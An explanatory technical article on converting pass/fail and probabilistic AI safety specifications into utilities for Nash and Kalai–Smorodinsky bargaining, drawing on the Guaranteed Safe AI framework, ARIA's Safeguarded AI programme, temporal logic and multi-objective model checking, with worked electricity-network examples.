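# Turning pass/fail and probabilistic safety requirements into utilities for bargaining

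## Safety requirements, verified policies and bargaining rules

Engineers who verify an AI system usually prove that a property holds, or that the probability of its failing stays below a stated limit. Bargaining theory, the branch of game theory that studies how parties with different interests can agree on one option, instead requires a number for each party and option that measures how good the option is for that party. When several parties with different safety requirements have to agree on one AI system, someone has to convert the proved results into these numbers. There are several ways to do this. They rest on different assumptions, and the choice among them can change which system a given bargaining rule picks from the same list.

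The question arises most directly in research on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. Since 2022, some of that research has included a proposal to use a bargaining rule to choose among policies. A policy is a rule for how an AI system acts in every situation it may face.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general framework in which a system counts as guaranteed safe when it comes with a quantitative guarantee based on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides evidence that others can check, ideally a formal proof, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

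The verifier proves that a policy meets its specification relative to a world model. Without a world model, it could only prove facts about which outputs follow which inputs, and harm happens further downstream. Any probability of harm it establishes is therefore a probability inside the model. Modellers attach probabilities to what they do not know where they can. For unknowns where they cannot, of which human behaviour is the standard example, the model may contain a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to check the specification against every one. The model itself can still be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if it is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved to satisfy its specification should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and n is a thousand, this is about 0.999, so model error alone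 could add a risk of roughly one in a thousand.

The same paper ranks verifiers by strength, from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. Ad hoc testing is level 1. At level 9, the verifier reports a sound bound, meaning the true probability of failure in the model is no higher than the reported figure. According to the paper, strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

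For a worked specification one has to turn to ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public body that funds research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that models the consequences of another AI's actions and lets it operate only within agreed limits. David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad, was the programme's first director and wrote its founding thesis. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, describes formal specifications as "predicates about counterfactual probabilities". A predicate is a statement that is either true or false of the thing it describes. His example, with the notation slightly simplified, runs:

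E over ω ∼ Ω of [ for some person v: Harmed(v) in WorldModel(AIController)(ω), and not Harmed(v) in WorldModel(DoNothing)(ω) ] < 10⁻⁴

Here ω is one way that all the unknowns might turn out. For each ω, the world model runs twice, once with the AI in control and once with the AI doing nothing. An ω counts as a violation if at least one person is harmed in the run with the AI in control but not in the other. The specification requires the total probability of violations to be less than one in ten thousand. A person who would have been harmed anyway does not count against the AI. The number of victims and the severity of their injuries make no difference, and saving one person does not offset harming another.

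This formula contains two yes-or-no tests, one inside the other. The inner test checks whether anybody suffers a harm of the relevant kind in a trajectory, which is a complete course of events in the model. The outer test checks whether the probability of such harm is within the limit of 10⁻⁴. It ignores how far the probability is from the limit, so policies with probabilities of 0.00009 and one in a billion both pass.

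A *requirement* is either a formal safety property of what happens or a limit on the probability that the property fails. The *violation probability* p is the probability, under a given world model, that a policy breaks the requirement, and the *satisfaction probability* is 1 − p. A *verified policy* has a checked proof that bounds its violation probabilities. The *certified bound* is the upper limit on p that the verifier proved, which may be well above the true p.

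### Where the bargaining comes in

Somebody must decide whether the limit is 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻³, and which harms it covers. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, the specification encodes society's risk criteria, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. But deliberation can end without agreement, and a single specification may then not legitimately represent everyone affected.

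In the 2022 blog post *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, Dalrymple sketched a bargaining mechanism as part of a plan to split the construction of a powerful AI system into many separate services. Some services help people express what they want in the formal language of the world model. Others search for policies that do well under various weightings of those wishes. A "bargaining solver" then calculates each stakeholder's utility from deploying each policy and selects a Pareto-optimal solution, meaning that no alternative would be better for one stakeholder without being worse for another. The solver may use a publicly verifiable source of random numbers, so the solution can be a *lottery over policies*, in which the parties agree on probabilities and a draw decides which policy to deploy. Finally, the stakeholders compare the proposed policy with the course the world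 would otherwise take and decide by something like a weighted majority whether to go ahead.

The post leaves open how the solver gets its utilities. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a longer explanation from April 2023 that davidad proofread, Kolly and Segerie report that most of the stakeholders' wishes would be negative constraints, such as not raising anyone's probability of dying, because the plan aims to avoid catastrophe, not to capture human values in full. The certificates would bound the probability that a policy respects those constraints. Yet the solver works on each stakeholder's expected utility, and Kolly and Segerie list how to evaluate each stakeholder's losses and gains among the unsolved difficulties. The plan therefore did not state how to convert the probabilities into utilities.

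By March 2024 Dalrymple considered the post largely outdated by the ARIA thesis, but he had kept the bargaining idea in the thesis, as part of a work area called the "sociotechnical gate". Researchers there were to develop ways for diverse groups to deliberate about acceptable risks, suggest "quantitative bargaining solutions" that could help in training one system against several objectives, and design go/no-go decisions on each deployment. In a later revision of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) moved this work from the machine-learning area to the area that builds the programme's common tools, as TA1.4.

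In October 2024, ARIA offered £3.4 million for up to eighteen months of work on TA1.4. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), named two technical routes to a bargain. The first is to aggregate "reach-avoid specifications" into an overall trajectory-scoring function, which assigns every trajectory a number. A reach-avoid specification requires a system to reach a set of desired states while staying out of a set of forbidden ones, so a trajectory either meets it or does not. The second route is to explore the Pareto frontier, the set of all Pareto-optimal policies, and find the policy on it that a bargaining rule selects. The first route combines the parties' requirements into one score for each trajectory before anyone compares policies, whereas the second needs a separate score from each party for each policy.

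ARIA funded six teams. Its overview of them, *Safeguarded AI*, lists a project called "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems: A Social Choice Approach", led by Markus Brill of the University of Warwick. Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, for example by voting.

The programme around these teams has since changed direction. In November 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a group to develop the machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that many of the needed capabilities would soon arrive by default. The agency also dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems such as power grids and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects instead, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple became technical advisor,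 and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

In *Safeguarded AI*, a new thesis published in May 2026, Ammann keeps TA1.4 and again wants "quantitative bargaining solutions" for combining people's views on acceptable risk, adding that information about those views may be partial or uncertain. Specifications can still set an upper bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The thesis omits the earlier sociotechnical gate and trajectory-scoring function. Bargaining remains a research question with funded teams, but the programme no longer has its own machine-learning area in which to train policies against whatever bargain those teams devise.

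### Utilities, the fallback and two bargaining rules

Bargaining rules need *cardinal utilities*, not just a ranking of outcomes. The differences between these scores are meaningful, and only their zero and unit are arbitrary. Suppose a party scores three outcomes at 0, 25 and 100. If these are utilities in the sense that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern established in 1944, the party is indifferent between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 25% chance of the best outcome and a 75% chance of the worst. Doubling all three scores, or adding 7 to each, doesn't change this. Squaring them gives 0, 625 and 10,000, which preserves the order but makes the middle outcome equivalent to only a 6.25% chance of the best.

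*Stability, Fairness and random walks* (2017) presents the standard bargaining problem as one in which two parties must agree on how to divide something. If they fail, each receives an amount fixed in advance, even though some agreement would have given both more. The outcome without agreement is the *fallback*, and the parties' scores for it form the disagreement point. Parties A and B give option x the scores a(x) and b(x), and f denotes the fallback. A party's *gain* from x is its score for x minus its score for f.

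John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties should choose the option with the largest product of gains:

maximise [a(x) − a(f)] × [b(x) − b(f)], where neither gain is negative

The rule multiplies the parties' gains, so it responds to proportional changes. Switching options raises the product if A's gain grows by a larger factor than B's shrinks. An option that leaves either party with no gain has a product of zero.

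Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published their alternative in 1975. It measures each party's gain against the most that this party could hope for. Let a_max be A's highest score among the options that neither party finds worse than the fallback, and b_max the same for B. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* is the Pareto-optimal option that equalises the shares

[a(x) − a(f)] / [a_max − a(f)] = [b(x) − b(f)] / [b_max − b(f)]

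A finite list may contain no option with exactly equal shares, in which case the rule picks the option whose smaller share is largest.

A case with three options shows that the rules can part ways. The fallback scores 2 for A and 1 for B.

| Option | Scores (A, B) | Gains (A, B) | Product of gains | Shares of largest gain (A, B) | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12, 4 | 10, 3 | 30 | 100%, 60% | 60% |
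| Y | 9, 5 | 7, 4 | 28 | 70%, 80% | 70% |
| Z | 4, 6 | 2, 5 | 10 | 20%, 100% | 20% |

The Nash solution is X and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is Y. Allowing lotteries changes both solutions slightly. If the parties draw X with probability 20% and Y with probability 80%, their average gains are 7.6 and 3.8, which is 76% of the maximum for each, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule ranks that lottery above Y. The best lottery under the Nash rule draws X with probability 5/6 and Y with probability 1/6, which raises the product of the gains from 30 to about 30.08.

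When lotteries are available, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules are each the only rule that meets a particular short list of conditions. Both lists include the condition that changing the zero or unit of one party's score must not affect the choice. Nash also required that removing unchosen options should leave the choice unchanged. Kalai and Smorodinsky dropped that condition and required instead that a party should never end up worse off because the set of options has expanded in its favour.

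The feature of Nash's model that matters most for safety requirements is that it represents a negotiation only by its attainable scores and its disagreement point. Two negotiations that share both have the same solution, even if one is about dividing a cake and the other about choosing a controller for a power station. Once these are fixed, the policies, the proofs and the world model have no further effect on the solution.

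### A yes or no where the rule needs a number

The bargaining solver takes cardinal utilities as input, but a policy either meets a specification or doesn't. This is partly deliberate, since Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep pushing for more. To use a specification, the solver needs an *encoding*, a function that turns a party's requirement into a numerical score for each policy.

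Several papers from 2026 give reasons to doubt that asking the parties directly for their utilities is a practical way to avoid this problem. In *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), each stakeholder has a score for every alternative and a threshold that the expected score must reach, but the developer can observe neither. Customers may refuse to share their test data, and a safety team may be unable to put its thresholds into words or may have to keep them confidential. Stakeholders can, however, readily pass or fail a concrete proposal. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) likewise treats stakeholders' preferences as minimum criteria for approving a system. It recommends median-based procedures for settling a numerical threshold, and describes choosing the metric and its threshold together as an open problem.

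Pass-or-fail answers contain some of the information a bargaining rule needs. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) offers a simple reading of a stakeholder's minimum bar, in which approval means the stakeholder judges the proposal to be at least as good as the fallback, which is whatever the developer would otherwise deploy. In bargaining terms, the bar is the stakeholder's score for the fallback, so approval shows that the stakeholder's gain is zero or more, but it doesn't show the size of the gain, which a Nash product requires.

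In a small example of the difficulty, parties A and B must agree on one policy for an AI system, and each has a single requirement. As an illustration, the system could control an electricity network, where A is a hospital that must not lose power and B is an operator whose lines must not overload. Both parties accept the same world model and, for now, know the true violation probabilities in it rather than only certified bounds.

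| Option | Violation probability for A's requirement | Violation probability for B's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 0.1 (1 in 10) | 0.1 (1 in 10) |
| Policy P | 0.01 (1 in 100) | 0.01 (1 in 100) |
| Policy Q | 0.05 (1 in 20) | 0.00001 (1 in 100,000) |
| Policy R | 0.03 (about 1 in 33) | 0.001 (1 in 1,000) |

All three policies are safer than the fallback for both parties, so both have reason to reach an agreement. If A's limit were 0.05 and B's were 0.01, all three would also meet both requirements, and the specifications would give no reason to prefer one over another. The parties' rankings do not settle the choice either, because A prefers P to R and R to Q, and B's order is the reverse.

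The choice therefore depends on how much each change in violation probability is worth. Moving from P to R raises A's violation probability by 0.02, from 0.01 to 0.03, and lowers B's by 0.009, from 0.01 to 0.001. A's loss is more than twice B's gain in absolute terms, but B's gain looks larger in ratios, because A's risk triples while B's falls to a tenth.

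## The probability of meeting a requirement as a utility

The simplest encoding scores a policy by the probability that it meets the party's requirement. For the hospital, policy P scores 0.99, R 0.97, Q 0.95 and the fallback 0.9. The world model supplies these probabilities, so nobody has to ask the hospital how much it dislikes a power cut. If the hospital cares only about whether its requirement holds, these probabilities are also the utilities that a bargaining rule needs. That is a strong assumption, and the requirements people write often conflict with it.

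### Requirements as formulas

Verification researchers often write requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how events unfold over time. Its best-known version, linear temporal logic, evaluates a formula on one trajectory at a time. Hammond, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the standard operators, among them G for "at every moment", F for "at some moment", U for "until" and ¬ for "not". For the electricity network, one could write:

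- G ¬outage (always avoid): the hospital never loses power.
- F restored (eventually reach): at some moment, supply to the district returns.
- ¬overload U restored (reach while avoiding): supply returns at some moment, and no line overloads before then.

The third formula still holds if a line overloads an hour after supply returns. The formula (F restored) ∧ (G ¬overload), where ∧ means "and", rules that out too.

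"Always" also needs a time limit. Hammond and colleagues evaluate formulas on infinite trajectories. If a policy carries an independent 0.1% risk of an outage each day, it has about a 69% chance of avoiding outages for a year, but no chance of avoiding them forever. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses finite trajectories and adds an outer layer for probabilities. P≥0.9[G ¬outage] is true of a policy if the policy avoids outages with probability at least 0.9. The inner formula is evaluated on a trajectory and the outer formula is evaluated on a policy, as with the two nested tests in Dalrymple's harm specification.

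### From a formula to a utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from a party's preferences between lotteries, by which they meant any probability distributions over outcomes. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state the four axioms in a form close to this:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the party finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
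- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Independence: L is at least as good as M exactly when a mixture of L with any third lottery N is at least as good as the same mixture of M with N.
- Continuity: if L is at least as good as M, and M as N, then the party finds some mixture of L and N exactly as good as M.

A party's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the party ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function on outcomes. That function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

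In a world model with definite probabilities, a policy is a lottery over trajectories. If a party cares only whether formula φ holds, it is indifferent among all trajectories that satisfy φ and among all that violate it. For that party, a policy that satisfies φ with probability s is a lottery with just two outcomes, "met" with probability s and "broken" with probability 1 − s.

If one policy meets the requirement with probability s and another with a lower probability t, both give "met" with probability at least t and "broken" with probability at least 1 − s. They differ only in the remaining probability s − t, where the first policy gives "met" and the second gives "broken". By independence, the party can ignore the common part, so it prefers the first policy. Continuity holds automatically with two outcomes and restricts preferences only when there are more.

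Now let the utility of "met" be c and that of "broken" be d, with c greater than d. The policy's expected utility is

c·s + d·(1 − s) = d + (c − d)·s

With d set to 0 and c set to 1, the utility is an indicator, equal to 1 on trajectories that satisfy φ and 0 on the others. The expected utility is then s. Every other choice of c and d only moves the zero or changes the unit. Using s² or log s instead would rank single policies in the same order but give the wrong values to lotteries between them.

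Adalat and colleagues use this encoding for systems of several learning agents. Each agent's utility is its satisfaction probability if its requirement sets a minimum for that probability, and one minus that probability if it sets a maximum.

In the electricity example, the encoding implies preferences that we could check by asking the parties. The hospital's score for R, 0.97, is midway between its scores for P and Q, so it should be indifferent between R and a coin toss between P and Q. The operator should accept a lottery between P and Q in place of R only if the probability of Q is at least about 90%. The encoding also implies that the operator gains little from extreme safety. Moving from the fallback to R raises its score by 0.099. Moving from R to Q cuts its risk by another factor of a hundred but adds only 0.00099, one percent as much.

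This lets each party compare its own gains and losses, but it does not show how the hospital's loss in moving from P to R compares with the operator's gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that utilities of this kind do not by themselves allow comparisons between people, even when both scales run from 0 to 1.

### When the requirement is a threshold

A party that asks for "no outage, with probability at least 0.9" seems to care about whether s, the probability of no outage, reaches 0.9, rather than about s itself. Taken literally, its requirement is a step function of s, equal to 0 below 0.9 and 1 otherwise. Preferences that follow this function violate the Independence axiom.

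Suppose two policies have satisfaction probabilities of 0.99 and 0.91. Both pass, so the party is indifferent between them. If each is mixed half and half with a third policy at 0.85, the first mixture has a probability of 0.92 and passes, while the second has 0.88 and fails. The party therefore prefers the first mixture, although Independence requires it to remain indifferent. No utility function on "met" and "broken" can represent these preferences.

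Someone who wants to defend thresholds could reply that Independence is too demanding. The best-known evidence comes from a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But when a 66% chance of $2,400 is replaced by a 66% chance of nothing in both options, many of the same people prefer the 33% chance of $2,500 to the 34% chance of $2,400. This violates Independence, yet plenty of them see nothing irrational in it. But a defender of thresholds who rejects Independence must also give up expected utility, and with it the usual way of scoring lotteries over policies in a bargain, which is to average the scores of the policies.

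Another reply is to redescribe the outcomes. A regulator might value deploying a compliant policy in itself, whatever happens afterwards. The outcomes are then "compliant policy deployed" and "non-compliant policy deployed", and both mixtures score 0.5, because each has an even chance of deploying the policy at 0.85. Independence holds again. But a party with this utility gains nothing from an improvement from 0.91 to 0.99, and it seems strange for a hospital to be indifferent to such a reduction in the risk of power cuts.

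The problem arises only when the step is in the probability rather than the outcome. Economists have studied people who care about reaching a target, such as a minimum return, as well as how much they receive. According to *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility* (Diecidue and Van De Ven, 2008), adding the overall probabilities of success and failure to expected utility is equivalent to using a utility function with a jump. "No outage lasts four hours or more" is a harmless step in the outcome, because it classifies individual trajectories rather than policies.

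Specifications for AI systems often contain thresholds on probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing them in probabilistic computation tree logic, which can put such thresholds inside formulas, or as a set of linear inequalities on the probabilities of reaching certain states. In optimisation, such thresholds appear as chance constraints. Adalat and colleagues use satisfaction probabilities, without any threshold, as the agents' utilities. Among the equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone, they then look for one that meets a designated agent's threshold. Separating the utility from the threshold seems the most sensible reading of many real requirements, since a party can want its risk to be as low as possible and still refuse anything above a limit. However, the threshold then has no effect on the utilities.

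### Several requirements for one party

A party may also have more than one requirement. Suppose the hospital wants neither its power nor its heating to fail, and has to choose among policies K, L and M. The probabilities of meeting the requirements are unrealistically low to make the differences easier to see.

| Policy | Power never fails | Heating never fails | When failures occur | Probability that both hold | Average | Product |
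|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.70 | 0.70 | always together | **0.70** | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| L | 0.80 | 0.80 | never together | 0.60 | 0.80 | **0.64** |
| M | 1.00 | 0.62 | heating only | 0.62 | **0.81** | 0.62 |

The best policy is different for each way of combining the two requirements. The probability that both requirements hold is highest for K, where the failures coincide. The average of the two probabilities is highest for M, and their product is highest for L.

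The axioms allow the first two. If only the two formulas matter, the hospital's utility can be 1 when both hold, 0 when neither does, a when only the power stays on and b when only the heating does. Its expected utility is then

Pr(both hold) + a·Pr(only power holds) + b·Pr(only heating holds)

With a and b at 0, this is the probability of the conjunction. With a + b = 1, it is a weighted sum of the two satisfaction probabilities, with weights a and b. The right choice depends on whether heating is still worth anything to the hospital once the power is off. Hammond and colleagues train agents to maximise a weighted sum of satisfaction probabilities, and contrast this with work that optimises the conjunction.

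The product of the satisfaction probabilities is harder to justify because it can violate Independence. If one policy always keeps the power on but loses the heating, and another does the reverse, both have a product of zero. The hospital should then be indifferent between them and, by Independence, should also value a coin toss between them at zero. But the toss gives each requirement a satisfaction probability of 0.5, so its product is 0.25, even though one of the two requirements is certain to fail. The product equals the probability of meeting both requirements when their failures are statistically independent in the world model, but mixing policies can make them dependent.

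At low risk, the choice between the product and an equally weighted sum hardly matters. If the violation probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the product is 1 − p₁ − p₂ + p₁p₂, and the last term is usually tiny (0.0001 for P). The weights matter much more. If one party held both requirements in the electricity example, equal weights would favour P, but R would score highest once the weight on line overloads passed about 69%, and Q would score highest above about 95%.

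Some parties may refuse to set any weights. Shakerinava and colleagues model this with an axiom called Safety First, under which some outcome is so bad that any lottery with a positive chance of it is worse than every lottery without it. This violates Continuity. If one safe lottery is better than another, mixing any chance of the terrible outcome into the better one makes it the worse of the two, so no mixture is exactly as good as the second lottery. The party then needs two numbers, the probability of safety and the expected value of everything else, and uses the second only to break ties in the first.

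The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules cannot use such a pair, which may also overstate what people want. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

### What a training reward can express

A bargaining solver that compares finished policies can use any of these scores, but training a policy restricts the choice of score. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually train a policy on a scalar, Markovian reward, which is a single number at each step that depends only on the current state and action. They maximise the expected sum of these numbers, with later ones discounted.

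*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a Markovian reward can express a combination of several objectives only if the combination is equivalent to a linear weighting. Such a reward cannot rank policies by how many thresholds they reach, or maximise one objective subject to a minimum on another, except in degenerate cases such as when every policy meets the minimum. The paper also proves that, when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no new reward can make each trajectory's total reward equal a risk-averse function of its old total, such as the logarithm.

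These results depend on Skalse and Abate's strict definition of "express", which requires the reward to put all policies in the right order. If the reward only had to make one chosen policy optimal, a suitable reward would always exist for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate use the stricter definition because training in complex environments seldom finds the best policy, so the order of the others matters.

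Evaluating a single temporal formula can also require more than the current state, since whether a trajectory passes may depend on whether an overload has already happened. Adalat and colleagues handle this with an automaton, a small state machine that records the history relevant to the formula. Once the automaton's memory is part of the state, a reward of 1 at the end of each successful trajectory is Markovian, and its expected value is the satisfaction probability. This also works for a weighted sum of several satisfaction probabilities, but not for a threshold on them, because a threshold is still non-linear.

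### Severity, near misses and random targets

The most common complaint about the indicator is that it ignores severity. The requirement G ¬outage counts a two-minute outage the same as a two-week outage. It also ignores near misses, so a year in which the supply almost failed several times scores the same as an uneventful one.

The usual reply is to write a finer formula. Suppose the hospital can bridge an outage with generators, but is not sure for how long. It puts the limit at 1 hour with probability 0.2, 4 hours with probability 0.3 and 12 hours with probability 0.5. Its requirement is now that any outage ends before the generators stop. An outage of 2 hours meets this with probability 0.8, one of 6 hours with probability 0.5 and one of 20 hours never. If the fallback brings no outage with probability 0.90, and a single outage of 2, 6 or 20 hours with probabilities 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01,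 its score is

0.90 + 0.06 × 0.8 + 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.963

instead of 0.90. The hospital would get the same number from three ordinary formulas, which forbid outages of 1, 4 and 12 hours or more, by weighting their satisfaction probabilities at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

A change like this can remove the conflict between the parties. If the outages under P and R all last 20 hours and those under Q last half an hour, the hospital scores P at 0.99, R at 0.97 and Q at 1. Q is then the best policy for both parties, although none of the policies has changed.

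The construction is quite general. In *Expected Utility Without Utility* (1996), Castagnoli and Li Calzi start from a bounded utility function U that rises with the outcome and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. With a mild continuity condition, it then has every property of a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random quantity is at most x. So there is a random target V, independent of the lottery under evaluation, such that U(x) = Pr(V ≤ x). For a lottery with random outcome X,

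expected utility of X = Pr(X ≥ V)

which is the probability of doing at least as well as the target. They suggest that V could stand for what the person would get by opting out of the decision, for an uncertain minimum, or for what the person regards as a fair result, but find none of these readings completely convincing.

In *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) extend the result to Leonard Savage's theory, in which the probabilities are the decision-maker's own. They argue that targets are often easier to work with than utilities, and that organisations already use them. A government contractor may have an exact specification to meet, whereas a commercial firm has to guess what its customers will require.

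An indicator is therefore less crude than it seems, since every bounded utility is the probability of meeting some requirement with a random limit. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly allow bounded reward functions as specifications but exclude unbounded ones. To use a random limit, someone has to supply its distribution, which contains as much information as the utility function would. A single fixed limit is not enough. *Utility-Probability Duality* describes how to replace a utility function with a step that gives the same expected utility, but the position of the step depends on the probabilities as well as on the utility, so it can differ from policy to policy.

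The target also has to be independent of the policy's outcomes. If the storms that cause outages also damage the generators, all the outages may happen when the generators last only an hour. The fallback then meets the hospital's requirement with probability 0.90 instead of 0.963, even though the separate probabilities for outages and generators are unchanged. *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 2006) describes expected utility as the special case in which the target is independent. The remedy here is to include the generators in the world model and write the formula about them directly.

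If the world model is right, the hospital loses nothing from a near miss that leads to no harm. The better reason to count near misses is that the model may be wrong. Skalse and Abate make this point about policies trained in simulation, which may be more robust if they avoid both unsafe states and states from which an unsafe state is quickly reachable. Linear temporal logic cannot directly state what could have happened in a run. But with a fixed world model, an engineer can label the risky states in advance and require that the system never enter them (G ¬risky). The indicator then counts every near miss as a full violation, so a hospital that considers an outage worse has to keep both formulas and weight them differently, or score the margin of safety directly.

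## Computing a bargain over satisfaction probabilities

If each party's utility is its satisfaction probability and the world model can be written out in full, engineers can search all possible policies for the one that a bargaining rule selects, rather than starting from a list of finished policies. The tools come from multi-objective model checking, a branch of verification used to work out which combinations of probabilities a single policy can achieve.

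### From formulas to linear equations

The world model must be a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states, a starting state and a set of available actions in each state. The current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state, regardless of what happened earlier. The method treats these probabilities as exact, though a realistic model may only give ranges for them.

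Engineers combine the MDP with the automata that track the parties' formulas. Each state of this *product* consists of a state of the world model and the current state of every automaton. The hospital's automaton has two states, "no outage so far" and "an outage has happened". The operator's automaton for overloads also has two, so the product has at most four times as many states as the world model. Complicated formulas can require much larger automata. Building one takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, although Adalat and colleagues report that existing tools take only milliseconds for the simple formulas common in practice.

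When a run ends, the automata show which formulas held, so every run can finish in one of four final states: both requirements met, only the hospital's, only the operator's, or neither. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) uses a similar construction for infinite runs. It adds a final state for each set of formulas, and the controller can enter that state once it can guarantee those formulas with probability 1.

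For a given policy, let y(v, c) be the expected number of times that the policy takes action c in state v. Together, these numbers are the policy's *occupancy measure*. Every non-final state v must satisfy

Σ_c y(v, c) = start(v) + Σ_v′,c′ y(v′, c′) · Pr(v | v′, c′)

where start(v) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others. The left side is the expected number of departures from v, and the right side is the expected number of arrivals. A run enters a final state only once, so the expected number of entries is a probability. If F_A contains the two final states in which the hospital's requirement holds, its satisfaction probability is

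s_A = Σ_v,c y(v, c) · Pr(F_A | v, c)

Both formulas are linear in y. A solution gives a policy that takes action c in state v with probability y(v, c) divided by the total of y over all actions in v. This policy depends only on the current state of the product, and Etessami and colleagues prove that policies with more memory cannot achieve a better combination of probabilities.

### Why the achievable set is convex

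The achievable set contains every pair (s_A, s_B) that some policy achieves. It is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. To reach a point on the segment, the controller randomly picks one of the two endpoints' policies at the start and follows it throughout. Each party's satisfaction probability is then the average of its probabilities under the two policies, weighted by the chance of picking each.

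The equations also show that the set is a polytope, with flat faces and finitely many corners. Deterministic policies achieve the corners of the Pareto frontier, but the points between them can require randomisation. In a small example from Etessami and colleagues, three actions reach two targets with probabilities (0.6, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5). No single action gives (0.55, 0.25), but choosing the first or third with equal probability does.

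Listing all the corners can be impractical because their number can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states. Etessami and colleagues show how to approximate the whole frontier to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time, although a bargain requires only one point on it.

### Two optimisation problems and a worked case

Let d_A and d_B be the satisfaction probabilities under the fallback. The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms:

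maximise log(s_A − d_A) + log(s_B − d_B)

over all y ≥ 0 that satisfy the equations above. The logarithm is concave and s_A and s_B are linear in y, so this is a convex program, in which any local maximum is also the global one. It needs at least one policy that gives both parties a positive gain.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution takes three linear programs. Two of them find M_A and M_B, the highest satisfaction probability that each party can have without pushing the other below its fallback. The last one maximises a common share t:

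maximise t, subject to s_A ≥ d_A + t(M_A − d_A) and s_B ≥ d_B + t(M_B − d_B)

A line search also works. It tries a value of t, checks whether some policy achieves both probabilities, and raises or lowers t accordingly.

Suppose a storm leaves the network controller with one decision, whether to reroute power or wait. The probabilities for the two actions come from an example in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012), and the fallback is invented.

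| Option | Hospital's satisfaction probability | Operator's satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reroute | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Wait | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Fallback | 0 | 0.7 |

The controller decides once, so the occupancy measure is x for rerouting and 1 − x for waiting. The satisfaction probabilities are 0.1 + 0.3x and 0.9 − 0.3x, and the gains are 0.1 + 0.3x and 0.2 − 0.3x. The gains always add up to 0.3, so their product is largest when both are 0.15. The Nash solution is therefore to reroute with probability x = 1/6, which gives satisfaction probabilities of 0.15 and 0.85.

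The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. The operator does at least as well as in the fallback as long as x is no more than 2/3, where the hospital's gain reaches its maximum of 0.3. The operator's largest gain is 0.2, at x = 0. Setting (0.1 + 0.3x)/0.3 equal to (0.2 − 0.3x)/0.2 gives x = 4/15. Each party then gets 60% of its largest gain, and the satisfaction probabilities are 0.18 and 0.82. Without randomisation, both rules would select waiting, since rerouting for certain leaves the operator worse off than the fallback.

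### Larger models

A linear program for a realistic model can be too large for a computer's memory, so Forejt and colleagues solve a series of simpler problems instead. For each one, they weight the objectives and find the best policy for the weighted sum by value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. They use the result to choose the weights for the next problem. The final policy chooses once, at random, among the deterministic policies found in these steps.

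On a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory, the algorithm traced the trade-off between two objectives in a scheduling model with 2.46 million states in about an hour and a half. A model of team formation with 908,000 states took 13 seconds with two objectives and 142 seconds with three. The earlier linear-programming method ran out of memory on both models. The objectives included quantities such as time and energy as well as probabilities, and the same algorithm handles both.

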